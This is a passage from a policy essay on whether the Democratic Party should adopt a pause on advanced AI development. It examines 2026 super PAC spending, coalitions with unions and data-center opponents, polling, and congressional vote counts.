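| Leading the Future | $37.6 million | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million together) |
| Public First | about $26.4 million | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, and Anthropic employees |
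| Other groups that wanted stricter rules | about $18 million | Tech workers and investors, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |

Totals vary with the method, and Gage puts the industry side at only $27.9 million. By either count, groups that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future.

The two networks spent more than $20 million of this on one Democratic primary in New York City. Public First backed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future opposed him. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry's donors gained little from their spending.

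Public First is the more natural ally for a pause, but its main funder, Anthropic, builds the systems that a pause would stop. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the nonprofit not to spend at least some of the company's money on elections. CNBC (2026) said the donors aimed to influence the AI bills that Congress was already developing, and none of the leading bills would have halted AI development.

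Democratic donors have shown some interest in funding a fight with the AI industry. Some of them fund Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that attack candidates with ties to AI companies. Tomorrow Together, led partly by Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million in spending in October. Leading the Future was losing donors at about the same time. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. They also report that an aide to Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving to the network.

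But in Gage's account, these newer groups think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. A donor who wants Democrats to stand up to rich technology executives may be satisfied with higher taxes on data centers. Money for a pause would more likely come from people who think AI could kill them, many of whom work in the industry. Transformer's list of donors to Public First already includes researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as an Anthropic engineer who gave nearly $1 million.

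Causes already tied to a major party spend more on elections. The League of Conservation Voters' super PAC spent $44.5 million in the 2026 general election, and Everytown, a gun-control group, spent $34.7 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. Each spent more in a few months than Public First did in the whole cycle. Almost all of that money helped Democrats, so the figures reflect what a party may expect from a cause as much as what the cause can raise.

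Democratic leaders who backed a pause would risk losing some industry money. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $104,300 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and $96,000 to his deputy, Katherine Clark. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, received about the same. A party leader can easily replace these sums, though the technology sector as a whole gives Democrats far more than this.

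The earlier finding that threats raise more money than victories do probably applies here. Trump's opposition gives supporters of a pause the kind of opponent that helped the ACLU and the Sierra Club raise money. But pause supporters could cite his opposition in fundraising appeals whether or not the Democrats adopted their demand.

### Organization

Parties have helped movements grow by supplying volunteers, mostly while out of power. Groups that demand a pause have few members, so they could gain more from volunteers than from anything else a party offers.

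The current size of the groups calling for a pause is hard to establish, because American nonprofits report their budgets in tax returns that appear many months after the year ends, and concern about AI rose sharply only in 2026. PauseAI, the best known of them, began in 2023 as a volunteer network, and its early protests drew dozens of people. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, is much richer, having received cryptocurrency in 2021 that was then worth about $665 million. Its 2025 statement against superintelligence collected more than 100,000 signatures, mostly online, compared with the 2.3 million that the nuclear freeze campaign collected on paper.

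Unions could supply members. The American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members, and the American Association of University Professors have already helped fund Guardrails Alliance. In return for supporting a pause, they would probably want limits on AI in classrooms and protection against employers who replace staff with it. A pause on more advanced systems would not meet those demands, because they concern today's products. Construction unions might oppose a pause, since their members build data centers. Pause groups that ask for labor's support could therefore have to take a side in a dispute among unions.

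Opponents of data centers are the other obvious allies, and in November they were far more successful than anyone else in AI politics. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry in all but one. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) describes measures that halted projects, imposed moratoria or banned data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American data center capacity. Local campaigns about noise and electricity costs may therefore slow AI more in the near term than any bill in Congress.

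Local opponents of data centers want something different from a pause. A company can satisfy a town by building elsewhere or paying for its own power plant, but neither would stop it from training a more powerful model. If pause groups backed local bans in exchange for volunteers, they would have to defend bans on data centers that mostly run existing products that many of their own supporters like.

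These campaigns also bring together people from both parties. Gage describes data centers as the fight in which left-wing and pro-Trump populists jointly oppose the technology industry. A pause movement that became openly Democratic could recruit left-wing populists more easily but would probably lose much of its pro-Trump support.

In January 2027 Democrats will take over Congress with two years left in a Republican president's term, as they did in January 2007. More than 100,000 people marched against the Iraq war that month, but the movement's protests then shrank. If that pattern repeated, Democratic volunteers would be easiest to recruit right away and hardest to keep after 2028, if the party won the presidency. The pause movement might keep more of them because its most committed supporters think their own lives are at risk, as young men did during the Vietnam draft, though most Democrats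 who came to a rally would probably not feel that way.

### Votes at elections

A party gains votes from an issue mainly among people who care a great deal about it and have not already chosen a side. Many people were worried about AI, but very few based their vote on it.

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a September poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity." Sixty percent of voters believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, and the leaders of all the major companies were calling for slower development at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding that only 10 percent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. These answers suggest that a majority would welcome slower progress, although none of the questions was about a pause.

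Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, compare that worry with voters' priorities in October. Fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, which tied the subject for 19th place. The economy led with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem.

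An NBC exit poll appears to contradict this. Gage reports that 56 percent of those polled called AI and data centers either crucial to their choice or a major influence on it. But voters asked directly about AI can call it a major factor along with many others, while voters asked for a single issue have to choose. The exit poll is good evidence that voters were thinking about AI, but not that it changed what they did.

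The possible gain for a party is therefore small. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 voters rank AI first, as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and six of them switch to the Democrats because the party supports a pause. The Democrats' lead would grow by 1.2 points. With the Siena figure of about five in 1,000, one of those five switching would add 0.2 points. These examples may overstate the gain, since some people who rank AI first might want more of it.

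Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Public First, replies that politics is "about stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction." As Hashim and colleagues point out, guns and abortion have seldom been among most voters' top issues either, but people who vote on them can still decide elections. A pause movement could become similarly influential, but supporters of gun rights and opponents of abortion spent decades building groups that told members how to vote, and no pause group could yet do this on a similar scale.

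Democratic campaigns thought the wider subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about AI or technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, but the basic count is hard to dispute. Campaigns also usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it.

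Most of these ads linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates called for pauses on data centers, and one ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns had evidently learned that attacking the industry was popular, but they had spent much less on finding out whether voters supported a halt to AI development.

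The industry's super PACs often avoided the subject. According to Sledge's count, they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior."

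Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the November results. Hashim thinks it decided hardly any votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centers played a part in several key races. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future had spent at least $4.8 million to help Graham.

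Hashim's view fits the evidence better. Democrats also won in places where AI was not prominent, and many of the industry's candidates would have lost anyway in a national swing large enough to flip more than 40 House seats. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, but all except one were Republicans. The results still show that a Democrat could attack the AI industry in a conservative state and win, which matters to a party deciding how far to oppose the industry.

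### Votes in Congress

Adoption has been most valuable in the legislature, where a party can unite almost all its members behind a cause. The incoming Democratic majority is unusually large. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected the party to hold as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, with some races still undecided. The table shows how many votes those seats would yield at several levels of support. If everyone votes, a bill needs 218 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate to pass, and 290 and 67 to override a veto.

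| Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0% | 115 | 25 |
| 90% | 5% | 244 | 53 |
| 90% | 19% | 268 | 59 |
| 100% | 25% | 305 | 67 |

The top row uses the level of support that House members gave the Green New Deal, which would leave a pause far from a majority. The second row uses the levels from the earlier example of a fully adopted cause. At those levels, a pause would pass the House easily but fall seven votes short in the Senate. The 19 percent in the third row is the share of House Republicans who voted for same-sex marriage in 2022. With that much Republican support, a pause would still fall one vote short of ending debate in the Senate.

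A pause would become law over Trump's objection only in the last row. That would take the votes of every Democrat and 11 of the 44 Republican senators. Those 11 votes would be harder to win if Democrats made the pause a party cause.

Ninety percent is also optimistic for a party this large. Some of its new members represent Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, and they will soon have to defend those seats in a less favorable year. Democrats had majorities of about the same size in 2009, and members from coal and oil states still stopped their climate bill. In the House, at least, the party could lose 43 of its 261 members on a pause and still pass it without any Republican votes.

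President Trump would probably veto a pause law. In September he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Hashim thinks the election could change his mind, because Trump hates to lose and may blame the advisers who led him to this position. That is plausible for a safety law the AI companies accept, but much less plausible for a law that would stop them from developing their next models, unless Trump could present it as part of his own agreement with China.

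### Legislative priority

Governing parties pass more major laws on the issues they own. If that pattern holds for AI, a Democratic Party that owned the issue would pass AI laws when it governed, but it could easily do so without supporting a pause.

The Democratic Party has already found easier ways to win the public's trust on AI than demanding a pause. GZERO Media notes that Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 election for governor of Virginia partly by promising that data centers would pay their fair share for electricity, and that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York adopted a similar message. Other Democrats advertised their work to protect children or accused insurers of using AI to deny medical care. These problems affect people now, and legislators can offer remedies without asking anyone to give up a useful product.

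A party could build a strong reputation on AI this way within a few years, much as Democrats have kept theirs on health care through decades of disagreement over national insurance. Voters would then trust the party on AI, and it would feel little pressure to go further and back a pause. If Egan is right that lawmakers respond less to public opinion on issues their party owns, a poll showing majority support for a pause would have less effect on Democrats once they owned the issue than it does today.

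Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the national framework that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed. The bill would include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and he thinks it could pass in the first few months of 2027. Such a law could come close to a pause if officials refused to approve new models until companies met the standards. It could also make a pause less likely, because an approval system might reassure people whether or not it worked, much as antinuclear protest faded once the government seemed able to manage the danger.

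Congress passes few of any majority's priorities when the parties share power, and Democratic leaders have not listed a pause among theirs. The AI industry did lose some of its power to frighten members of Congress. It entered three competitive general-election races through Leading the Future and lost all of them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

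Democrats could help more by blocking bills. Leading the Future most wants a federal law that overrides state AI rules, and from January a Democratic Speaker can refuse to schedule a vote on one. States such as California and New York could then keep and extend their own rules. It was much easier for earlier causes to stop Congress from acting than to get it to act, as a pause would require.

### Is the pause unlike earlier causes?

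Supporters of a pause would be partly right to object that their demand is too unusual for these precedents to apply, but some of the differences make adoption by a major party less useful.

Time is the most serious problem. The Christian Right waited 42 years from its first platform victory to the end of *Roe*. The catastrophe that Jacob Coxon warned of in September could come by the end of the decade, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October that AI might become able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. If they are right, a pause may come too late even if a party adopts it in its 2028 platform and wins that year's election, because the new president could not sign it into law until January 2029.

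Urgency can also speed politics up. Medicare became law only five years after the Democrats committed to it, and alarming incidents during 2026 moved opinion on AI faster than years of campaigning had. But the closest precedent, the nuclear freeze, is discouraging, because the House passed a freeze resolution only three years after the first proposal and it stopped nothing. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best chance to pass any AI law comes right after the midterms, before the presidential primaries begin. A party takes longer than that to adopt a cause fully.

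A pause may also require other countries to take part. Congress can order American companies to stop, but only a president can negotiate with China, so a party without the White House can do little to secure an agreement. It could hold hearings, fund research into how each side might verify a deal, and make a deal look politically safe for the president. But most of the senators who influenced Ronald Reagan on arms control came from his own party.

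The claim that a pause lacks a natural voting bloc is weaker. Union members gained wages and contracts from their alliance with the Democrats, whereas nobody would receive money if AI development stopped. But most people who voted against abortion gained nothing material either. They had a strong moral belief, churches that brought them together every week, and organizations that told them which candidates shared it. The pause has supporters who believe in it just as strongly, but they have nothing like the churches, and a party can't supply those.

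The best argument that AI is different is that the two parties' voters are not deeply divided on it, as they were on most of the subjects discussed here by the time activists had to choose a side. In the September poll, 17 percent of Trump's voters and the same share of Harris's thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Republicans also campaigned on the subject. A super PAC that Trump supported attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

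Republican leaders and commentators had begun to change this. David Sacks, an investor who helped shape Trump's AI policy, suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, described Democrats as united behind company leaders who wanted to slow AI down. Republican voters who hear slower development described as a Democratic idea will probably like it less, as happened with climate change. This could happen even if the Democrats never adopted a pause.

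### The case for a Democratic home

Democrats who want the party to own AI as an issue argue that voters distrust the industry, Trump has taken its side, and nobody has yet persuaded the public that either party has the answer. Bores made a version of this case in his campaign. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that he thought Democrats had struggled because nobody had given them a clear vision of what to do about AI. Tech Oversight warns that returning to light regulation and Silicon Valley fundraising would betray the party's voters and cost it support in 2028.

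Supporters of a pause would risk very little Republican support if Democrats adopted their demand. No Republican has sponsored a bill to halt AI development, and the party's leaders oppose much milder rules. Causes with so little support to lose gain the most from adoption, as the earlier House arithmetic showed.

A cause that stays neutral between the parties also has no one to schedule hearings or votes on it. Democratic leaders will decide what both chambers vote on for at least two years, and they owe their positions to other Democrats. A hearing at which executives testify under oath, or a House vote on a pause, even one that later fails in the Senate, would make members take a public position. Activists could then use those votes in primaries, as anti-tax groups did with Republicans.

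Groups have the most power over a party before it picks its nominee. None of the potential 2028 Democratic presidential candidates whom Axios contacted in August had embraced a pause, so a group that brought volunteers and money to the early primaries could still win a commitment from the candidate who most wanted its help.

### The case against

Many people who work on AI safety want to keep both parties involved. Public First built an arm for each party because, in Gage's summary, it believes both have to own the issue. One reason is the Senate, where Democrats need at least four Republicans to pass a law and 11 to override a veto, even with 56 seats. The president who would sign or veto that law is a Republican who calls fear of AI a conspiracy. Each Republican who decides that a pause is a Democratic cause makes a pause before 2029 less likely.

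They worry more about what would happen afterward. A pause has to last until companies can meet its safety conditions, which could take longer than one party stays in power. If Democrats passed one alone in 2029, Republicans could campaign against it and repeal it in 2033, or sooner if they won Congress and the president accepted the repeal. Knowing this, companies could keep their research teams and chips ready. A pause that ends before anyone has solved the safety problem may only delay the danger, whereas an environmental rule repealed after four years has still made the air cleaner during that time.

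China, or any other party to an international agreement, would also have less reason to accept limits if it expected the next American president to abandon them.

November's results made the bipartisan approach harder. The Democrats Public First supported won, but most of the Republicans it supported lost, including candidates in Texas, Alabama and Florida. Mike Lawler of New York, the Republican sponsor of the bill on voluntary standards for AI agents, also lost his seat. The Republicans who remain in Congress mostly represent safe districts, where a primary challenger backed by Trump is a bigger threat than a Democrat. Advocates will have fewer Republican allies to work with, however careful they are to stay neutral, though they can argue that this makes each remaining ally more valuable.

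Some Democrats object out of concern for the party. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, summarizes a report by Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, a center-left group allied with the technology industry. Vorland argues that hostility to technology companies has driven away working-class voters and young men who use the companies' products every day. He cites polling from November 2025 in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category had −2. The midterms weakened this argument, since Democrats ran ads attacking the industry in more than 130 races and did very well. The argument is stronger against a pause than against those ads, because a pause could take away products that voters expect to get, and a higher electricity rate for data centers would not.

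The two camps are partly arguing about different years. Until January 2029, a pause can't become law without Republican votes or a Republican president's signature, and open adoption by the Democrats would make both less likely. After that, a Democratic president might sign one, and that president's promises would matter more than the views of a few Republican senators. Candidates will make those promises during 2027 and early 2028, while pause groups still need Republicans in Congress. The groups could try to manage this by asking individual candidates in both parties for commitments and not seeking a place in the Democratic platform until the convention. The environmental movement did roughly this in the 1970s and kept Republican allies for about a decade.
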